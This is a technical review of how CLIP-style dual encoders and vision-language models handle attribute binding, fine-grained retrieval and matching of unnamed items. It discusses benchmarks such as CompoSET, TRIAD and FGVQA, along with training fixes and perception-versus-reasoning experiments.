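Combining several objects into one vector can make retrieval much worse. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) encoded the description of each object in a scene separately. These single-object vectors were nearly perfect for finding images by a fine-grained attribute, but when they were averaged into one query, top-ten recall was 0.094, compared with 0.230 for an ordinary CLIP query.

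### Two images, two captions, four similarities

To test binding, researchers give a model two images and their matching captions, then compute the similarity between each image and each caption. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Image A: red plate, black chair | Image B: black plate, red chair |
|---|---|---|
| "A red plate and a black chair" | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| "A black plate and a red chair" | 0.27 | 0.33 |

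The **text score** tests whether the model picks the right caption for each image. The model passes here because the right caption has the higher similarity for both image A (0.30 vs. 0.27) and image B (0.33 vs. 0.32). The **image score** tests whether it picks the right image for each caption. The model fails here because the caption about the red plate is more similar to image B than to image A. The **group score** requires passing both, so the model fails it too. Benchmarks report the percentage of items a model passes on each score.

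If all the vectors have length 1, the four similarities are related in a simple way. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the caption vectors and $i_A$ and $i_B$ for the image vectors. Then

$$(c_A \cdot i_A + c_B \cdot i_B) - (c_A \cdot i_B + c_B \cdot i_A) = (c_A - c_B) \cdot (i_A - i_B).$$

The correct pairings can therefore score higher than the incorrect ones only if exchanging the colours moves the caption vector and the image vector in similar directions. In the example the difference is 0.04, so the model was somewhat sensitive to the exchange. It still failed because image B scored higher than image A with both captions.

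A model that assigns random similarities to the four image-caption pairings passes the text and image scores 25% of the time each. It passes the group score 16.7% of the time, because the two correct pairings must rank as the top two, and each of the six possible top twos is equally likely.

### Winoground and VisMin

Winoground (Thrush et al., 2022) introduced this test. The two captions in each of its 400 items contain the same words in a different order. Dual encoders still do badly on it. The best of the 22 that Delisle and Perona (2026) tested for *CompoSET*, a newer benchmark, had a group score of 15.2%.

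Winoground failures are hard to interpret, though. Language experts searched the Getty Images library for a photograph to match each caption, so the two photographs in an item can differ in setting, layout and style. Diwan and colleagues later found that some items are hard for reasons unrelated to word arrangement, such as ambiguous pictures or a need for common sense.

In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) tried to change only one object, attribute, count or spatial relation at a time. For objects and attributes, an image generator repainted one region of an everyday photograph, for example to replace a dog on a couch with a doll. For counts and spatial relations, they generated whole scenes, then erased objects or swapped their positions. At least four of five annotators had to approve each item in each of four rounds of checks. Only 26% of the generated images passed the first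 round, mainly because the counting and spatial scenes looked unnatural. The benchmark has 2,084 items.

Models at the time did fairly well on objects and attributes, where dual encoders beat VLMs. Both kinds of model scored below chance on spatial relations and had trouble with counts. Awal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 64,392 examples from the same automated process. The fine-tuned model improved on many other tests of fine detail and on ordinary image search, so better training data can fix part of the problem.

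### CompoSET: one edit in a crowded scene

*CompoSET* (October 2026) has stricter controls. It consists of 80 generated scenes, such as a display cart in a sculpture garden, and about 22 edited versions of each, which makes 1,776 pairs. Scenes average about 21 detectable objects, compared with 5 in Winoground. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average, whereas the two images in a Winoground item differ in about 97%. One of the researchers reviewed every pair and discarded 22.4% of the attempts.

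The 16 types of edit fall into four groups. Eight concern what an object is or how it looks, two concern how many there are, two concern position, and four concern actions and states, such as a folded or crumpled newspaper. Twelve types modify a single thing, such as turning a red tin blue. The other four swap something between two things, so that a red tin and a blue bottle become a blue tin and a red bottle. A model can find the right caption after a modification by detecting something blue in the picture, but after a swap both captions mention the same colours and objects, so the model has to match each colour to its object.

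All 22 dual encoders had a group score below 16.7%. The best, SigLIP-2 SO400M, reached 13.9%. The table shows group scores, in percent, for three others. CLIP B/32 is a small early version of CLIP. DreamLIP's developers trained it on detailed machine-written captions, split into short pieces that each counted as a correct match for the image.

| Edit | CLIP B/32 | SigLIP SO400M | DreamLIP B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
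| All 16 types | 4.4 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Modify a colour | 20.4 | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| Modify a pattern | 6.3 | 21.5 | 29.4 |
| Modify a material | 1.7 | 16.4 | 12.2 |
| Modify a shape | 2.6 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| Modify transparency | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Replace an object | 5.9 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| Swap two colours | 2.2 | 3.2 | 18.6 |

Colour shows the effect of binding most clearly. All 22 models scored 16 to 36 points higher on modified colours than on swapped ones, although the scenes were the same. On swapped colours, every model except DreamLIP scored 5.8% or less. The models also struggled with edits that don't involve binding. None scored above 5% when an object moved or disappeared, though neither edit requires working out which object has which property.

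Most models scored two or three points lower when a longer caption also described the rest of the scene, presumably because the edited phrase then contributed less to the vector. DreamLIP's score stayed about the same.

Delisle and Perona conclude that training a model to reject captions with swapped words doesn't help it with edited images, because NegCLIP, which was trained this way, scored 7.0% while a CLIP model scored 7.8%. But that CLIP model has a finer patch grid and different training data. CLIP B/32 is a closer comparison because it is the same size as NegCLIP, and it scored 4.4%. Training on swapped captions may therefore help slightly.

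### What a score below chance means

The similarity between image vectors is a simpler explanation for the very low swap scores than Delisle and Perona's, which is that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing. An original image and its edited version have nearly the same vector, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.986, so a model that prefers one caption for the original will usually prefer it for the edited version too and fail the item. This failure is equivalent to a VLM repeating its answer after an edit. The 16.7% chance level doesn't account for it because that figure assumes four unrelated similarities.

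What's Up, an older benchmark of objects in different positions, shows this. When an object was on top of another, CLIP B/32 chose "on" over "under" 92.2% of the time. When it was underneath, CLIP chose "under" only 22.3% of the time. It chose "on" for most pictures, and its group score for this pair of words was 3.9%.

A dual encoder that cannot detect an edit would therefore score close to zero on *CompoSET*, not 16.7%. SigLIP-2 scores 13.9%, so it probably detects some of the edits. Reporting how often a model gets all the comparisons wrong would help distinguish a systematic preference for the wrong pairing from a failure to detect the edit.

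VLMs need a different procedure because they don't produce similarities. On 200 of the pairs, the researchers asked three VLMs to choose between two captions or two images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.0%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the dual encoders. Random guessing would get all four choices right about 6% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the benchmark's captions. Gemini picked the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second, so the researchers asked every question in both orders.

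### From two candidates to 13,000

*TRIAD*, a benchmark by Wu, Ju and colleagues (November 2026), tests how much the number of candidates matters in image retrieval. In its fashion test, each query combines a photograph of a product with up to three conditions, such as "like this scarf, but blue and not patterned". Each of the 1,000 queries has its own pool of 1,000 products, of which one or two are correct on average.

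Because a query can have several correct answers, the benchmark uses mean average precision (mAP). If a query has $R$ correct products, and the $k$-th of them appears at rank $r_k$, its average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{k=1}^{R} \frac{k}{r_k},$$

and mAP is the mean over all queries. For example, if the two correct scarves come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. CLIP scored 0.185 on the fashion test. The best embedding model, a general term for models that turn text or images into vectors, scored 0.547.

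The researchers then retested three embedding models with the pools enlarged from 1,000 products to about 13,000, nearly the whole collection. Each model's mAP fell by only about 0.03, and their ranking stayed the same.

The composition of the pools explains why. Each original pool contains about 20 hard negatives, products that nearly fit the query but break one of its conditions or look very similar. The other 980 or so are mostly random products. If each hard negative had a 10% chance of outranking a given correct product, and each random product had a 1 in 100,000 chance, then on average 2 hard negatives and 0.01 random products would rank above the correct one. Adding 12,000 random products would raise the total from 2.01 to 2.13, about as much as adding one hard negative.

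An embedding model also encodes each product separately, so a large pool doesn't cause the trouble VLMs have keeping track of many images at once.

Pool size may matter more in other collections. The original pools already contained many of the closest near misses, but a retailer with millions of products would have more near misses as well as more unrelated items. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment with only three of their 17 systems and one of their six tests.

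*TRIAD* also shows that, in 30 of 34 comparisons, the type of near miss most likely to reach the top ten was a product that met every positive condition but had the one property the customer had ruled out. A request for a scarf that is "not patterned" still contains the word "patterned", which may bring its vector closer to those of patterned scarves.

### Training on a model's own mistakes

If near misses cause most of the errors, they should also make good training examples. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) builds on this idea, starting with a CLIP model's own mistakes. For example, a search for someone playing chess alone returned a picture of several people around a chessboard. A language model first checked that the result was wrong, then wrote an instruction for the smallest edit that would make it right. An image generator produced three edited versions, and the researchers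 kept the one closest to the original. They edited wrongly matched captions in the same way.

CLIP then trained on the edited picture as a correct match and the original as an incorrect one. With 107,000 such examples, it ranked the correct image first for 46.1% of captions in a test on everyday photographs, up from 44.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. It ranked a correct caption first for 62.6% of images, up from 60.5%. The gains disappeared when the researchers edited randomly chosen examples instead of the model's errors, and mostly disappeared when they used the errors as incorrect matches but left out the corrected versions.

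Binding improved only a little, from 62.6% to 64.8% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) on a test where the model chooses which of two captions assigns the right attributes to the right objects. Better training examples make a dual encoder more accurate, but it still encodes each image as one vector.

### Reading the query and the image together

A reranker is a model that reads the query and a candidate together instead of comparing two vectors. It usually reorders the results of a faster system. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) describes an embedding model and a reranker, both based on the VLM Qwen3-VL. The embedding model encodes the query and the image separately. The reranker receives both in one prompt and outputs whether the image meets the requirements, and its score comes from the probability that it answers "yes" or "no".

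*CORE*, a paper from September 2026, reports that embedding models of this kind often fail to tell apart scenes with the same objects and attributes in different pairings, although the same underlying VLM can do so when used as a reranker. This suggests that the vision encoder isn't the main problem in these cases, because the reranker could not separate the images if the encoder had lost the difference. The detail is probably either lost when the model condenses the image into one vector or kept in a form that cosine similarity can't detect.

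The comparison isn't perfect, since the two versions go through different fine-tuning. The reranker also has the advantage of processing the image with the query available. If the query mentions a black plate, it can check the plate, whereas an embedding model has to select in advance which of twenty objects and their properties to encode. Results from *CompoSET* support the idea that the single vector causes the failures. Jina-embeddings-v4, which builds on a VLM but produces one vector per image, scored only 8.5%.

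According to Sina's *AI看图找相同的红色电话* (2026), a Chinese news article about *CORE*, the researchers tested vectors of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Longer vectors helped the model with swapped attributes but made almost no difference when one attribute was replaced with another.

The researchers also trained the embedding model so that its similarities followed the reranker's scores. According to Alibaba-NLP's *Core-Embed* model page, they used five generated images for each query, ranging from a perfect match to an unrelated scene, with a wrong attribute and a wrong object in between. The embedding model's average score on three tests of binding, fine-grained wording and negation rose by 5.7 points to 66.6%. The reranker trained on the same data averaged 82.7%, so much of its ability apparently didn't transfer.

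Reading the query and candidate together reduces errors but still leaves many. In *FRAME* (2026), which tests searches for objects by several attributes at once, a model that compares vectors put a correct object first for 48.9% of queries. A model that scored query and object together did so for 62.6%, with the same training data. The paper's method stores a separate score for each attribute of each object, then combines the scores that a query needs. It was more accurate than the embedding methods and still fast, but it works only if the system has learned to recognise the relevant attributes in advance.

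A reranker is also far too slow to run on every product in a large shop for every search, so engineers usually apply it to a short list from the embedding model. It can't recover products left off that list. In *TRIAD*, reordering the top 30 results with Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B raised mAP by 0.037 to 0.113 across all six tests, which was 41% to 77% of what a perfect reordering of those 30 would have achieved.

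## Matching things that have no name: "VLMs Need Words"

People can check whether two photographs show the same stranger by comparing the faces, without having a word for the exact shape of the stranger's nose. According to *VLMs Need Words*, from April 2026, VLMs are bad at this kind of matching because they compare images by naming what is in them. When an item has no name, the model falls back on a vague or invented description, even if its internal vectors hold enough detail to find the match.

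### Known and unknown faces, parts and shapes

The test uses the dot-matching format described earlier, with four candidates, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. In three settings, the researchers compared items that have names with items that don't.

- **Object parts.** The 23,154 questions use photographs of things such as bicycles, cars and sheep. The researchers sorted the marked points by hand. A bicycle's pedal has a name, but they counted the joint between its head tube and top tube as nameless.
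- **Shapes.** Ten common shapes, such as a star and a circle, stand against "squiggles", tangled curves that a program draws through random points.
- **Faces.** Celebrities stand against AI-generated strangers. An image generator made four new pictures of each person with different poses, lighting and clothes. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models couldn't rely on gender or ethnicity. A celebrity counted as known only if the model could name him in at least one of the four pictures.

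The models answered either immediately or after written reasoning. The researchers also got an answer by comparing the similarity of the language model's internal vectors, as in the earlier dot-matching study. They report results from the layer where this worked best, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Items | Faces, at once | Faces, reasoning | Faces, vectors | Shapes, at once | Shapes, reasoning | Shapes, vectors |
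|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Known | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Unknown | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Known | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unknown | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Known | 50.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 | 72.7 | 91.8 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unknown | 36.5 | 34.2 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 89.3 |

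Every model did better on known items. Reasoning greatly helped the smaller models with stars and circles, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on squiggles by 19 points, presumably because the model reasoned from descriptions that didn't fit.

The raw gap between known and unknown items is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vectors were also worse at matching unknown items. Strangers' faces may be harder to tell apart in these pictures, for example if the image generator kept celebrities' features more consistent. Recognising a face may also make its vectors more distinctive, since these vectors come from inside the language model. A better measure is how far the model's best answer fell short of its own vectors. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the shortfall was 2.7 points on known shapes and 45.2 on squiggles. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was nearly the same on known and unknown faces, at 7.6 and 8.4 points.

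Object parts mostly follow the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.3 points below its vectors on named parts and 13.7 points below them on nameless ones. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B had to find the point on a second car that matched the top of the rear window. It described two of the candidates as the top of the rear window, although one was at the bottom, and picked the wrong one. The smallest InternVL3.5 model and Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, but both scored close to chance when they answered immediately, so they had little matching ability that names could improve.

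The same idea applies to painting styles. When asked which of four paintings matched the style of another, Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning scored 73.0% when it could identify the painters and 37.2% when it couldn't. Gemma-3-4B again did not show this advantage.

### From a patch of pixels to "star"

To test whether the models use names, the researchers applied the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vector at any layer into the word it is closest to producing. For a star in Gemma-3-12B, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and" in the early layers, "triangle" and "pointed" around layers 31 to 33, "star" at about layer 34, and later "five", perhaps for the number of points. For one part of a squiggle, it gave "legs".

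They then measured how much the words for two items overlapped. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the sets of words that the lens gives for items $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard distance is

$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|W_A \cap W_B|}{|W_A \cup W_B|}.$$

If one shape gives "star", "five" and "pointed" and another gives "kite", "four" and "pointed", they share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Known shapes and faces had higher average distances than unknown ones from layer 4 onwards.

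These names may not be words in the everyday sense. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) asked a VLM about the shape of a coloured marker in English, German, French or Chinese. Partway through the model's computation, the study replaced the output of certain attention heads with their output from a run with a different image and language. In 82.0% of cases the model then named the shape from the other image, but it always answered in the language of the original question. A separate group of heads supplied the language. The model therefore seems to retrieve a concept before finding the word for it, so VLMs may need concepts rather than words.

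### Teaching a model ten new names

So far the evidence is only correlational, and known and unknown items differ in more than their names. For example, a squiggle is more complicated than a star. The researchers therefore gave ten squiggles names and tested the same shapes again. If the squiggles were hard only because they are complicated, learning names for them should not help.

"VLMs Need Words" trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B on single-image tasks, such as "What is this shape called?" None of the training examples required matching shapes across two images. The table shows the models' percent accuracy on the matching test after this training, when they answered immediately.

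| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary objects, such as "cup" and "anchor" | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| People, such as "John" and "Mary" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |

The written reasoning changed too. Before the training, Qwen3-VL-2B described the reference squiggle as a tangle with a "roof-like" top, found that feature only in candidate B, and wrongly chose B. After learning ordinary names, it no longer mentioned the lines. It called both the reference and candidate D a "stack of bricks" and chose D.

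This shows that learning a name is enough to let a model match shapes that it previously couldn't, which the comparison between stars and squiggles could not establish. It doesn't show that the missing name was the original fault, because learning ten names also means practising telling ten squiggles apart, and Qwen's internal vectors became better at matching them after the training. With the same practice, the type of name also mattered, but ordinary words worked best for Qwen and meaningless strings for Gemma. "VLMs Need Words" notes that the strings are longer, at about 4.7 tokens (the pieces in which a model reads text) against one for an ordinary word, which may affect how easily each model learns them.

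### Learning to compare without names

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same two models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. The models then matched squiggles they had never seen with 98.7% accuracy, higher than Qwen's accuracy after learning names. They also did well on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Qwen scored 99.4% on 4×4 mazes, up from 34.2%, but only 62.8% on 10×10 mazes. The models had no names for these shapes, and the words that the logit lens showed for them were less distinct than after the naming training. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to compare the images directly.

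Some of this skill carried over to photographs, although the training contained only squiggles.

| Items | Qwen3-VL-2B, before | After | Gemma-3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown faces | 41.1 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 38.8 |
| Known faces | 77.1 | 89.8 | 49.8 | 60.8 |
| Nameless parts | 32.4 | 38.1 | 25.7 | 27.8 |
| Named parts | 36.6 | 52.3 | 26.1 | 35.5 |

The rise on unknown faces from 41.1% to 60.4% is impressive for a model trained on scribbles. But in the other three comparisons, the items with names gained more. If the training had taught the model only to compare without names, we would expect the nameless items to gain at least as much. Part of the improvement may come from understanding the task better, which would also help the model use names. Qwen learned more than the multiple-choice format, since it also got better at describing, in its own words, what had changed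 between two computer-drawn scenes. The share of its answers that a judge model rated 8 or more out of 10 rose from 24.7% to 33.1%.

The study's models are all small by current standards, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and its two training experiments used only the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models. The problem may shrink as models get larger. On unknown faces, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL's best answers was 29.7 points below that of its vectors at 2 billion parameters, 16.5 at 4 billion and 8.4 at 8 billion. But on squiggles the gap was still 29.0 points at 8 billion. GPT-5.5 did far worse than people on tangrams, which have no agreed names, but that test required matching descriptions to pictures. Nobody has run the naming experiment on a model of that size.

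### Same object or not: TWIN

If a small model can learn to compare from a thousand pairs of squiggles, it might learn to do so more generally from a large set of lookalike photographs. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta et al., December 2025) introduced TWIN, a training set of 561,000 questions about whether two photographs show the same object.

The photographs come mostly from Amazon customer reviews of 1,836 household products. Matching pairs show the same product in different settings. For the non-matching pairs, the researchers used CLIP to find similar-looking products, and human annotators kept the hard cases, such as two white vases with slightly different outlines. The researchers also used an image generator to make near-copies of some products, such as a speaker without its red logo. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct yes-or-no answers,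 with no description of the difference.

FGVQA is a test set of 12,000 questions from six sources. Half of the questions show two images and ask whether they match. The other half show a reference image and three more, and ask how many match it. Random guessing scores 37.5% overall. Four of the sources cover landmarks, artworks, birds, and wild animals and plants, none of which are in TWIN.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on all six after training on TWIN. InternVL3.5-1B gained much less, from 51.3% to 54.2%. In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on a selection of TWIN's harder pairs. The table shows their results (the "newer" columns) beside those of Marsili and colleagues.

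| Source | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | After TWIN | Newer: Qwen3-VL-4B | Newer: after TWIN pairs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIN's own test set | 50.1 | 67.3 | 82.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Shop products | 43.5 | 61.8 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Landmarks | 53.9 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 64.3 | 82.5 |
| Artworks | 55.5 | 66.0 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 93.8 |
| Birds | 60.7 | 75.1 | 83.6 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Animals and plants | 54.4 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 98.8 |
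| Mean | 53.0 | 67.0 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 92.9 |

The human scores are rough, because four people answered only 20 questions per source.

The older model's gain of 14 points transferred well to birds, animals and plants. But the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B beat it by 6 points, and training Qwen3-VL-4B on similar pairs added only 2.5 points to its mean. It got worse on the product photographs that most resemble its training data. All of the net gain came from landmarks and artworks, where the untrained model had scored 50.9% and 54.0% on the yes/no questions. Half of those pairs match, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer every time. The training may mainly have taught it where to set the threshold between "same" and "different".

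That could also explain an oddly large gain in the original study, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 56.8% to 95.7% on a separate yes/no test of sensitivity to shape. The main results combine matching and non-matching pairs into one accuracy figure, so they can't distinguish better perception from a better threshold for calling a pair a match.

Marsili and colleagues also varied the training data. Training on 5,000 pairs did not improve the model's score on TWIN's test set (48.5%), but the score rose as more pairs were added, up to the full 561,000. With 250,000 pairs, carefully chosen lookalikes gave a mean of 63.1%, against 58.6% for random non-matching pairs, though random pairs were slightly better for landmarks and birds. Training on explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly helped, with a mean of 53.8%, against 57.5% for reinforcement learning on the same 136,000 pairs.

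The losses elsewhere were small. Qwen2.5-VL-3B dropped 1.5 points on reading text in photographs and 2 points on school maths problems. InternVL3.5-1B lost 1.2 points on animals and plants because, after training, it named the species less often and instead compared visible features such as feather colour. Naming had worked better in poor light or when something hid part of the animal.

### Edited pairs: the Micro Edit Dataset

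TWIN's pairs differ in viewpoint and background as well as in the object, so the Micro Edit Dataset is closer to the single-attribute edits in the benchmarks. Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination at a Glance*, built it from two collections of captioned photographs. A large Qwen model chose suitable photographs and wrote an instruction for a small edit, which Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out. The Qwen model then rewrote the captions for both versions, and a text-only model wrote a sentence about the difference. The dataset has over 50,000 image-text examples covering 11 types of edit, including objects, attributes, counts, positions and actions. People checked a sample of 1,000 pairs.

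The training teaches a model to describe the edit. If $I(x)$ and $I(\hat x)$ are the encoder's vectors for the original and edited images, $Z$ is the text decoder and $d$ is the description of the difference, the model minimises

$$\ell\big(Z[I(x) - I(\hat x)],\; d\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual error in predicting text.

The researchers tested the models on 165 four-option questions made by the same process, and on 35 natural pairs taken from MMVP.

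| Model | Edited pairs, before | After | Natural pairs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.7 | 51.6 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.5 | 47.6 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 34.7 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 51.4 |

People scored 95.2% on the edited pairs. GPT-4o scored 51.3%, so training brought a 7-billion-parameter model level with a much larger model of the time. But with only 165 questions, chance alone moves a score by roughly 4 points or more, up or down, about a third of the time. The natural set is even smaller, and the gains there are two questions for Qwen2.5-VL and four each for LLaVA and Llama.

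Scores on established benchmarks mostly improved after the training. Qwen2.5-VL gained 9 points on counting and 4 on matching points between images. Qwen2-VL lost 2 points on a test of fine-grained perception, the skill the training was meant to improve, and LLaVA's score on a general perception test fell slightly.

Training a model on several lookalikes at once has its own risks. He, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *C2FT*, found the categories that Qwen3-VL-4B confused, such as similar aircraft or landmarks, and trained it on groups of images from those categories. Its average over six tests rose from 57.7% to 83.0%, but ordinary training on one image at a time reached 79.1%. In four of the six tests, the model has to name a category, so much of the improvement came from learning more names. Without the safeguards of shuffling the images and mixing in single-image examples, the model learned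 to list several similar answers instead of choosing one. Its score on general questions about photographs dropped to 51.4%, about 10 points lower than before any training.

### What a repair says about the cause

Learning names for the squiggles and practicing comparison each fixed the models' matching, so neither result proves that the lack of names or of practice caused the original failure. But because a little training was enough, the models' design didn't prevent them from comparing shapes. They probably had too little reason to learn how.

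LLaVA gained 9.4 points on edited pairs even though Bai and colleagues kept its encoder frozen. That is about as much as Qwen2-VL gained, and they did train its encoder. LLaVA's new correct answers must have come from details that the encoder already supplied, or from familiarity with the kinds of edit that the editing process tends to make. The bird questions in FGVQA give a similar result, and familiarity with the edits can't explain it because TWIN has no birds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on these questions rose by 14 points, while a simple classifier that identified bird species from the model's encoder vectors went from 72.3% to 72.4%. At least for birds, the model seems to have learned to make better use of the information its encoder already supplied.

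The encoder is also part of the problem. In a separate comparison on general benchmarks, Bai and colleagues got more than half of the improvement from training all of Qwen2.5-VL by training only its encoder. However, according to *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), scaling up encoders or their web training data brings only limited gains in telling similar categories apart, and the way they are trained can matter more. Guo and colleagues bypassed the VLM's encoder for difficult regions. Their model selects a suspicious area, a separate tool compares the two areas using encoders trained without captions, and the model receives the result as numbers. This raised the mean on FGVQA to 80.7%, although the model used the tool on only 12% of questions. Giving the model enlarged crops through its own encoder instead gave 75.6%.

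Training on lookalikes barely reduced two kinds of error. On MMVP, which consists of image pairs that CLIP confuses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved one more pair out of 150 after the full Micro Edit training. On VLMBias, which includes images of five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes, training on TWIN raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 17.2% to 17.4%.

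## Is seeing or reasoning the weak step? Experiments that separate the two

Researchers often attribute errors that persist after training, such as those about five-legged dogs, to a perception bottleneck. This means that correcting what the model sees would raise its score more than correcting how it reasons from what it sees.

To put this in symbols, let $A(s, r)$ be a model's accuracy with seeing $s$ and reasoning $r$, each of which is either the model's own or perfect. Perception is the larger bottleneck if

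$$A(\text{perfect}, \text{own}) > A(\text{own}, \text{perfect}).$$

Suppose a model sees the decisive detail in 60% of questions about a shelf of mugs, reasons correctly in 80%, and needs both to answer. If the two are independent, it gets 48% right. Perfect perception would raise that to 80% and perfect reasoning to 60%, so perception is the larger bottleneck. These gains of 32 and 12 points account for only 44 of the 52 points the model is missing. In the remaining 8% of questions both steps fail, so fixing only one isn't enough. Sorting every error into either "perception" or "reasoning" hides this overlap.

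A bottleneck in this sense is specific to one model on one task. It can also have two causes, because a perfect description of the image makes up both for details the encoder lost and for details the language model received but didn't use.

### One puzzle, two repairs

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tried both repairs on the same task. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that if someone says "gavagai" in the presence of a rabbit, the word could mean the rabbit, a part of it or something else about the scene. In the test, a model sees one picture that shows a new concept and up to five that don't, then decides whether another picture shows the concept.

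An image generator drew animals that each combine one of eight body shapes, one of five skin textures and one of five markings, and people removed the faulty pictures. If a camel covered in plain bird feathers is an example of the concept and a pig with the same plain feathers is not, the concept must be the camel's shape, because that is the only difference between them. The researchers named the three properties in the prompt and explained that only one matters. Six of the eight pictures to classify in each puzzle don't show the concept, so they averaged the accuracy on pictures that show it with the accuracy on pictures that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure.

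They first had each model look at single pictures and choose the shape, texture and markings from lists. The model then solved the puzzles from these choices, written out as text ("own readings" in the table below). To remove perception errors, they replaced the choices with the true attributes. To remove reasoning errors, they gave the model's own choices to a program that eliminates candidates without error and guesses when the remaining candidates disagree.

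| Model | Pictures | Own readings | Correct attributes | Own readings, perfect reasoning | Larger bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.530 | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.780 | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.518 | 0.587 | 0.683 | 0.820 | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.563 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 0.785 | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.515 | 0.559 | 0.555 | 0.811 | Reasoning |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 0.828 | Reasoning |
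| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.522 | 0.520 | 0.533 | 0.650 | Reasoning |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.578 | 0.672 | Reasoning |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.610 | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.721 | Reasoning |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 0.793 | Perception |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.576 | 0.632 | Reasoning |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.675 | 0.667 | Perception |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.691 | 0.647 | Perception |
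| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.824 | 0.650 | Perception |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.511 | 0.563 | 0.906 | 0.638 | Perception |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.782 | 0.663 | Perception |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 0.718 | Perception |

Reasoning was the larger bottleneck for nine models and perception for seven, although InternVL3.5-2B was nearly tied. Model family mattered more than size. InternVL3.5-14B named the texture correctly in only 39% of pictures (chance is 20%), but it solved the puzzles almost perfectly from correct text. Qwen3-VL-32B named 91% of textures correctly and gained more from the program.

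For most of the weaker reasoners, the hard part was finding the rule. When the models received the rule and a verbal description of the new picture, 15 of the 16 scored at least 0.976. They had particular trouble combining clues. Suppose the example is a horse shape with snake scales and cow patches, and the counterexamples are a squirrel with snake scales and a camel with cow patches. The squirrel rules out the scales and the camel rules out the patches, which leaves the horse shape. Given the correct attributes, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.954 when one counterexample was enough and 0.717 when it needed two.

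Small errors in seeing also add up, because each puzzle has three to seven pictures. Gemma 4 31B named the texture correctly 84% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would name the texture correctly in all four pictures of a four-picture puzzle about half the time.

Whether seeing or reasoning looks like a model's weaker step can depend on how each is measured. In their main analysis, Ogata and colleagues measured the loss from poor reasoning by giving the model correct attributes, and the loss from poor seeing by how much those attributes raised the model's score. A model that can't solve the puzzle even with correct attributes gains little from them, so this method understates how poorly it sees. Qwen3-VL-2B misidentified the markings in nearly half the pictures, yet correct attributes raised its score by only 0.01. By the same method, Gemma 4 31B lost more to reasoning than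 to seeing (0.151 against 0.129). The table uses the fairer comparison from the paper's supplement, which reverses that result.

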